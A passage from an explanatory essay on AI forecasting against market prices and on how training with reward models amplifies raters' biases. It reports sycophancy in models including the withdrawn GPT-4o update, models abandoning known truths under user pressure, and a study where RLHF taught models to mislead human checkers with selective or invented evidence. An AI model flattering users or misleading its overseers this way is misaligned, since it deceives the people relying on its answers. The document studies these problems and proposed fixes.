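It isn't clear how the leading AI systems use market prices. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the market price on the due date. The system may have looked up the price, or it may have reached the same conclusion on its own for questions that were nearly settled. One of Cassi's earlier entries was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment based on crowd forecasts, but we can't tell from the name alone how the system worked.

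Published scores can also change even when the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their advantage over the market was the same on both dates. The index fell because the pool of resolved questions had become harder, which raised C. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore have suggested a change in relative performance that had not occurred.

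### The Federal Reserve test

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a convenient test of whether a forecaster can beat the market, because large markets forecast them and the outcomes are soon known. In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions since November 2024, using controls to keep later information out of the model. According to Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result, the AI did only as well as the market.

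This tie is partly to be expected, given the system's method. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed the prediction market Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices as its starting points. Someone who already watched those markets would have learned little from the system's forecasts.

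Good Judgment contrasts this with its own forecasters, who put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, so Good Judgment's forecasters scored better. But one correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was a sensible probability. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 100% has a better expected score than a forecast of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%. A forecaster who rounds every likely event up to certainty will score better than the market until one of those events fails to happen.

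A longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article, which found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets about Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and most are widely expected, so one or two meetings can determine the result of such a comparison. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which the prediction market Kalshi was more accurate than other forecasters on these decisions, largely because of the September 2024 meeting, the only one in the study that the other forecasters got wrong. Kalshi's traders had given more weight than the others to the unusually large cut that followed.

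### What a copied price is worth

A copied price is as accurate as the market was when the system copied it. The copy is usually much better than no forecast for someone with no other access to the market, but it adds nothing for someone who has already seen the price. It can do harm if that person mistakes it for a second opinion and becomes too confident, as in the earlier example of a copied 70%.

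An accuracy ranking can therefore put the less useful system on top. Suppose a market's probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.010 when compared with the true probabilities. One AI system copies the market and has the same error. Another works independently and has a larger error of 0.015, but its mistakes are unrelated to the market's. Someone who can already see the market's probabilities gains nothing by averaging them with the copy, which leaves the error at 0.010. A weighted average of the market (60%) and the independent system (40%) reduces the error to 0.006.

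*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from liquid prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone. This is good evidence that an AI system can add information to a market price even when its own forecasts are less accurate.

Some AI systems reportedly do beat market prices. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) cites one startup founder who says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who says theirs beat the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so these stories can't show how often AI systems beat the market.

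Such profits would also be compatible with the poor results on ForecastBench, because a trader can bet only on the market's few apparent mistakes, while a ForecastBench entry has to answer every question, including the many on which the market is hard to improve. Forecasters' average performance relative to the market also varies by type of question. Dominus found that they did best when the market price was near 50% and worst when it was close to 0 or 100%.

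Copying a price also means copying its mistakes. The best-known mistake in betting is the *favourite–longshot bias*, in which racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for outsiders, so the odds overstate an outsider's chance of winning. Prediction markets can have a similar problem with unlikely events in the distant future. If a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 3 cents, a trader who is sure it won't happen can bet against it for 97 cents and gain 3 cents, but perhaps only after two years. Unless the platform pays interest, a savings account may be a better investment, so traders have little reason to correct the price. A system that copied it would report a 3% chance when the real chance might be far lower.

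A market price may not be a good summary of what people think. Li and colleagues mention this problem, which the economist Charles Manski analysed in 2006. Suppose every trader stakes the same amount, betting on the event if they think its chance is above the price and against it otherwise. At a price of 70 cents, each bet on the event costs 70 cents and the matching bet against it costs 30, so 70% of the money, and therefore 70% of the traders, must be on the side of the event. From the price, we can tell only that 70% of traders put the chance above 70% and the rest put it below. The average belief could be anywhere from about 49%, if the first group are barely above 70% and the rest are at zero, to about 91%, if the first group are certain and the rest are just below 70%.

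These examples show how a system that predicted prices perfectly could mislead its users, but not that this often leaves people worse off than having no forecast. Market prices are accurate enough on most ForecastBench questions that the usual problem with copying them is that it adds no information.

### When nobody can check the answer

Many of the forecasts that decision-makers want can never be scored against events. They may want to know what difference a policy would make, but we can only observe what happens with it or without it, not both. Markets and AI systems can answer a *conditional* question, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins an election. But as Alexander explains, the answer may reflect a weak economy helping that party win, rather than the effect of its victory. Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast would then have the wrong target. Hospital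 records that depend on past treatment cause the same problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to study how well AI systems forecast the effects of decisions, using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, then compare the real effect with an AI system's forecast. They can't do this with the real economy. For questions about the effects of real-world decisions, or about the distant future, the only available yardstick may be what other people think.

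Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in a 2021 paper of the same name, deliberately uses opinion as the yardstick. The organisers ask skilled forecasters to predict the median forecast of another skilled group, and score them by how close they get. If the forecasters expect the other group to be right on average, their best strategy is to work out the true probability, so the organisers can get careful forecasts even on questions that will never resolve. When the researchers tried the method on questions that did resolve, its forecasts were about as accurate as those made under an ordinary proper score. They also used it to ask superforecasters how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19.

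Scoring forecasters against another group's median is weak when both groups share an error. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but expects the other group's median to be p + b. Their best report is then p + b, and honestly reporting p adds b² to their expected penalty. If they don't know about the bias, they probably have it too, and the scores won't reveal it. Success on questions that resolve gives limited reassurance, because forecasters learn from seeing those answers and get no such correction on questions that never resolve.

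Forecasts of AI progress show how serious a shared error can be. According to Alexander, both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then did. Suppose a forecaster had believed the chance was 40%. With the other group's median at 5%, reciprocal scoring would have given a penalty of 0.12 for honestly reporting 40% and no penalty for reporting 5%. Once the problem was solved, the Brier score would have given a penalty of 0.36 for reporting 40% and 0.90 for reporting 5%.

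Another approach is to predict what people would conclude if they thought for longer. Owain Evans and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Careful judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers combined a small number of them with many quick ones and trained models to predict the slow answers. The tasks were making rough numerical estimates and judging whether political statements were true. The team reported that their data had serious limitations and that the project fell short of its aims. The idea is still useful because a careful judgement is often closer to the truth than a snap judgement, but thinking for longer doesn't correct a false assumption that people never think to question.

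### Predicting experts' research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often AI models agree with experts about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question with no agreed answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers then scored each from 1 to 5, said how confident they were and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which the experts' preferences were clear. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the model they highlight, agreed 60% of the time.

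The label here is the experts' preference, while the outcome of interest is which project would produce more useful research. Discussing disagreements and dropping uncertain cases should remove a lot of random error. Neither step removes a bias that the experts share, such as a preference for familiar methods, and discussion could spread one participant's mistake to the others. Baig and colleagues openly say that they use human judgement as the ground truth because nothing better exists for a task like this.

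A low score is hard to interpret when it measures agreement with experts. Suppose the experts' shared habits lead them to prefer the better project in only 70% of the pairs. A model that always chose the better project would agree with them 70% of the time. A typical researcher with the same habits agrees 77% of the time, so the model would seem to have worse judgement. A model could also score low because its judgement is poor, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

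The test also has only 92 pairs. Guessing on that many would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in most runs, so Fable 5's result is close to what luck could explain. To learn whether the experts or a model had the better preferences, somebody would have to carry out the proposals, including some that the experts rejected, and compare the results.

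## How does training on a reward model enlarge raters' biases?

A reward model predicts which AI answers raters will prefer, so it also copies their mistakes. When developers train another AI model on its scores, those mistakes can grow. If raters slightly prefer one kind of answer, the trained model may end up giving that kind almost every time.

The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. The outcome of interest here is whether the answer is true.

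### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

Raters usually see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model that reads a prompt and a single answer and gives the answer a number, its reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write as

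P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that raters prefer the first answer. A difference of 0 means raters are evenly split, 0.405 means 60% prefer the first answer, and 2.2 means 90% do. Adding 10 to every reward would leave these differences unchanged, so no particular reward means "true" or "good enough".

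Training a reward model minimizes the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This is a logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted probabilities approach the shares of raters who prefer each answer. A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives the first answer a 60% chance of being chosen, raters choose that answer 60% of the time.

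Real reward models are far from perfect predictors. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, the ten models that Oprea and Bâra tested had AUROCs below 0.74, or up to 0.84 with added information such as the length of each answer.

### Two ways to get higher rewards

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, an AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the goal as maximizing

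average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π_base gives the probability of each answer before training and π gives it afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are. The number β sets how hard training pushes for reward, because a larger β makes drifting cheaper. The exact solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

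Developers can also use a reward model without changing the AI model. In *best-of-N* selection, the AI model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

### How a 60–40 preference becomes 96–4

Suppose a user states a false belief, and an AI model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, 60% prefer the agreeing one. The reward model learns to predict that 60% exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated. For simplicity, the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees.

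An agreeing answer then has a reward 0.405 higher than a correction. Since e^0.405 is 1.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 30 to 70, by 1.5^β. The last column of the table shows the result if raters instead preferred corrections 60–40.

| β | Rate of agreement if raters favour agreement | Rate of agreement if raters favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
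| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

The 96% is a problem because the raters' preference only predicts which answer people like, and the user needed a true one. If the preference itself were the outcome of interest, 96% would be fine, since most raters want agreement. The last column shows that the same process can also turn a mild preference for truth into very reliable truthfulness.

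Best-of-N is even less sensitive to the size of the raters' preference. In this example it returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N candidates agrees, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% with four candidates and 97% with ten. The result would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 51–49, because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest reward, however small the margin.

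Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the calculation. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Under the exact solution, training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the original model's answers and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers. The rate rises exactly when e^(βr) has a higher average among agreeing answers than among corrections. In the example with β = 1, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39%. A similar theorem for best-of-N replaces e^(βr) with a power of the answer's rank among the original model's answers.

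The factor 0.3 × 0.7 is the variance of the original model's behaviour. If the model never agreed with the false belief, this factor would be zero and training could not increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues write that the effect largely disappears when the original model is confident in its own knowledge, but this depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward (β). With the same raters, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time after training at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

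When β is small, only the *mean reward gap* matters, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters and the reward model matches them exactly, this gap equals the raters' average log-odds in favour of agreement, so the reward model contains all of their bias. The two are equal because the difference in rewards for any pair of answers is the log-odds that raters prefer the first, and the mean reward gap is the average of this difference over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction.

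An imperfect reward model doesn't escape the problem unless its errors are large enough. Let B be the raters' average log-odds, let ε be the reward model's average error on these pairs, and suppose all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The mean reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If raters favour agreement 60–40 and all the probabilities are between 20% and 80%, the gap must favour agreement as long as the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points.

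The mean reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections can mislead when answers of the same kind differ a lot. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the absurd answers have such low rewards that the mean gap is slightly negative. Very weak training reduces agreement, but once β passes about 0.1, agreement rises, reaching 75% at β = 5. Nearly all of that agreement is the plausible flattery that raters prefer to corrections.

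Conversely, agreement can decline under strong training even when its average reward is higher than that of corrections. This can happen when a few corrections are so well written that raters love them, because the exponential factor favours the answers with the highest rewards. Developers therefore can't always tell from average rewards which way a model will move.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

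Researchers at Anthropic looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used the features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. A 56–44 preference is weaker than the one in the example, but at β = 5 it would still raise agreement from 30% to 59%.

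A preference for agreement is not necessarily a mistake, since users are often right. To separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The paper applied this method to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing answers on a public website, and to Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

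| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Among the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 60–40 split in the example is therefore a realistic preference for agreement in general in two of the three datasets. A 60–40 preference for agreeing with false claims is realistic only for some kinds of claim and some groups of raters.

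Even raters who favour agreement only when the user is right could produce a model that agrees with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn from many valid claims that agreement earns a reward, and then agree with invalid claims too. The raters would then have no bias, and the fault would lie in how the model generalized from their choices.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. The figures for invalid moral claims fit this fairly well. The gap is by far the largest in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. It is small in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose as if they had written the requests. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters,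 so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Hiring more raters would not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the possibility that stressful working conditions shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If so, agreement among raters would not reveal the bias. The paper proposes ways to test for this effect but does not yet measure it.

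Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model inappropriately endorsed claims about three percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

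### Do reward models pass the preference on?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushes for a wrong answer. In some prompts, the user says "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenges the AI model's earlier reply. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any mistake, then compared the two sets' average rewards.

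On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that didn't. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

Some of the gap could come from style. Instructions to support the user may produce warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt was a good test of truthfulness. For example, one asked for the AI model's favourite colour, and the user guessed blue. The reward models were also small by commercial standards.

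To test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization, the researchers applied best-of-N to a different AI model, using the same reward model, and increased N. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of this AI model that had already gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version from before that training.

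A developer who tracks only the overall rate of agreement can miss the effect of training, because agreement rises on one group of prompts and falls on the other. Suppose raters favour agreement 60–40 on 35% of prompts and favour correction 60–40 on the rest, and the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time in both groups. At β = 5, the trained model agrees 76% of the time on the first group and only 5% of the time on the second, but its overall rate of agreement is still 30%.

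### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

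The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives corrections a reward 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' ratings give agreement a reward 0.5 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, corrections still earn 0.14 more than agreement. If they make up half, agreement earns 0.10 more. Training starts to favor agreement once the ratings' share passes 37.5%, even though neither signal has changed.

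Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong. Part of the problem was that users' approval served as both a training signal and a test of the result, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test.

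A worse target made GPT-4o more sycophantic than its previous version. OpenAI had trained both versions on reward signals, so the comparison isn't evidence that a reward model is worse than none.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still give in to persistent users. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a user who holds a false belief, never concedes and makes a new argument after every reply. They counted a model as giving in when it stated the false belief as a general truth. The table shows how often models had given in after 5 and 25 turns, on 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 that relied on a stereotype.

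| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false premises include the 2–8% of questions on which a model's first reply failed to correct the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which might have biased the results in its favour, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue the same point for 25 turns, so the five-turn results are probably closer to everyday use.

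Few of these failures come from missing knowledge. When Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analysed turns where the model gave in. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called agreeing a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

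Anthropic reports that sycophancy is markedly lower in Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The SPINE results show how much sycophancy remains, but not how much of it comes from reward models. Information about the user can also increase sycophancy after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

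### Is the trained model worse than the untrained one?

Sharma and colleagues note that human raters generally judge a model's answers to be better after RLHF. This is weak evidence about truthfulness, because the raters' judgements are the labels that might be flawed. A fair comparison with the model before RLHF requires another way to tell which answers are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made such a comparison using questions and programming problems with known solutions. They trained small AI models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on votes from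 Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing two very simple tests, which imitated how people usually check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate before training | People's error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

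After training, the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved of them more often. With the specialized reward model, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Each question had only two options, so people would have accepted fewer wrong answers, about half, by guessing than by reading the trained model's arguments.

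This is the strongest evidence here that training on a reward model can be worse than not training on one. But it comes from small, old models and people in a hurry, so it doesn't show that the same is true of current assistants.

Sharma and colleagues got results more favourable to reward models when they applied best-of-N to an earlier version of Claude, using the reward model behind Claude 2. The selected answers were less likely than the model's unselected answers to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

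The same researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. They instructed a model to agree with the user and selected its most persuasive answers from thousands of attempts. The reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored them below corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored them higher 45% of the time. Raters without internet access also chose the true answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

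A further test used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers from the deliberately sycophantic model. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness made the selection. Across all the misconceptions, selection with the reward model reduced sycophancy. Selecting for the flawed target was therefore much worse than selecting for truthfulness, but better than not selecting at all.

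An AI model that gets no training after its initial reading of large amounts of text is also a poor assistant. Tang and colleagues tested the small open model Olmo 3 in its raw form and in two trained versions. In its first reply, the raw version failed to correct the false premise in 52 of the 100 questions, compared with 37 for each trained version. On stereotypes, it gave in within 25 turns 8% of the time, compared with 44% and 62% for the trained versions. The stereotype result is weak evidence against training, because the raw model often repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, and Tang and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly. The trained versions had also gone through more than one kind of training.

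The results fit the theory's prediction that the effect depends on the prompt. Training on a reward model makes an AI model more truthful on prompts where raters reliably favour true answers, but can make it less truthful than it was before on prompts where raters favour agreement or can't recognize a mistake. People may still prefer the trained model overall because it is more useful in other ways, but the studies don't measure how many false answers people would accept in exchange for that usefulness.

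### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its corrections. Of all the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the original, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of what training was meant to achieve. In the 60–40 example, the penalty is 0.405, exactly the raters' bias, and the rate of agreement stays at 30% however hard training pushes. Reducing it below 30% would take a larger penalty.

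Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The method depends on an automatic detector for answers that agree with the user, and agreement can be subtle. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps because they support the user's view only through a selective choice of facts. Those answers keep their full reward, so training makes them more common. In the example, agreement would rise from 30% to 42% at β = 5 and to 74% at β = 10, where most of it would be the kind the detector misses.

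Developers would also need to know which of the user's beliefs are false. If they applied the penalty to every prompt, it would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. For simple facts, they could check the belief against a reliable source, but then they could reward true answers directly. The penalty would be most valuable on questions where raters can't tell what is true, but there developers would also find it hardest to know when to apply it.

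## Do good accuracy and calibration scores earn unwarranted trust?

The reward model in the 60–40 example predicted raters' choices perfectly, so a developer who tested it on more of the raters' choices would have found nothing wrong. Developers publish such test results in papers and sales material, and some systems display a confidence figure beside each answer. People trust these numbers too much if they rely on them even though the numbers leave out something important.

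### What a score on the label leaves out

Averaged over all cases, the expected Brier score is the sum of the *irreducible error*, which no forecaster can avoid, and the cost of wrong forecasts:

E[(q − Y)²] = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(q − p)²].

A developer who has recorded only the label Z cannot calculate the second term. They can apply the same formula to Z, but it then measures how far the forecasts are from the probability of Z.

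In the earlier two-group example, the model forecast 0.6 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. These forecasts matched the label rates exactly, but the true probabilities were 0.3 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

| Forecast | Brier score against the labels | Brier score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.225 | 0.315 |
| A constant 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

The irreducible error is 0.225 in both columns, so the model's extra 0.09 against the outcome comes entirely from the second term, where each forecast's error of 0.3 is squared. A developer with only the labels would report that the model beats a constant forecast, when it is worse than one.

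A score on the label is still informative if somebody knows how often the label is wrong. The two squared errors, (q − Y)² and (q − Z)², differ only when Y and Z differ, and then by at most 1. If 5% of labels are wrong, the true Brier score can be at most 0.05 worse than the measured one, and a model that matches 95% of those labels must be right about the outcome at least 90% of the time. In the two-group example, at least 30% of the labels are wrong, so the measured score guarantees very little. Even when the overall error rate is low, there can be a serious problem if the errors fall mostly on one small group.

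### Why agreement between raters is a weak check

Developers often check labels by having several people judge the same cases. Suppose raters choose between a true answer and a flattering falsehood, and each independently picks the true one with probability z. Two raters then agree with probability

z² + (1 − z)².

Two raters agree 82% of the time whether 90% of raters choose the true answer or 90% choose the false one. When raters are evenly split, they agree only half the time, so a shared bias towards the false answer can make the labels look more reliable. Low agreement is a useful warning, but high agreement may come from shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

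Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a reward model on new comparisons by the same raters has the same weakness. They add that shared working conditions can make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The true margin of error is then about 4.6 times the one calculated by treating all 1,000 as independent. Nobody has measured this correlation directly for the people who rate AI answers, so the real loss of information could be much smaller or larger.

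### When a perfectly accurate reward model is a poor teacher

Accuracy can mislead even when the target is correct. Developers usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can improve an AI model more slowly than less accurate ones do.

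In *policy gradient* methods, each update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The size of the updates depends on the *reward variance*, meaning how much rewards vary among the answers the AI model is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same reward, the updates are tiny. This can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, because the large differences in reward could all involve answers that the AI model almost never writes.

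Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows with

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this limit ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of AI model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The inaccurate reward model works because it gives a single good answer a much higher reward than every other answer.

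To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia rather than a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the five trained reward models, whose results were in between.

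| Reward used to train Pythia | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking with low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

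The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training with one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training with the true reward. Improvement during the first pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

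Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may eventually fall. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the AI model.

This is an optimization problem, separate from the problem of flawed targets, since the experiment's target was correct by design. Training with the low-variance reward model still improved Pythia's answers, so it was better than no training, though worse than training with some other reward models.

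A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows that mistakes in a reward can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers become more common during training. In the simplest version of their theory, the push towards an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose an AI model writes a poor answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.19. If training pushes the model toward each answer by the answer's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, the push is 0.123 for the mediocre answer and only 0.008 for the excellent one, because the model rarely writes it. The model soon writes mostly mediocre answers, and progress can stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave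 the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer would get a positive push.

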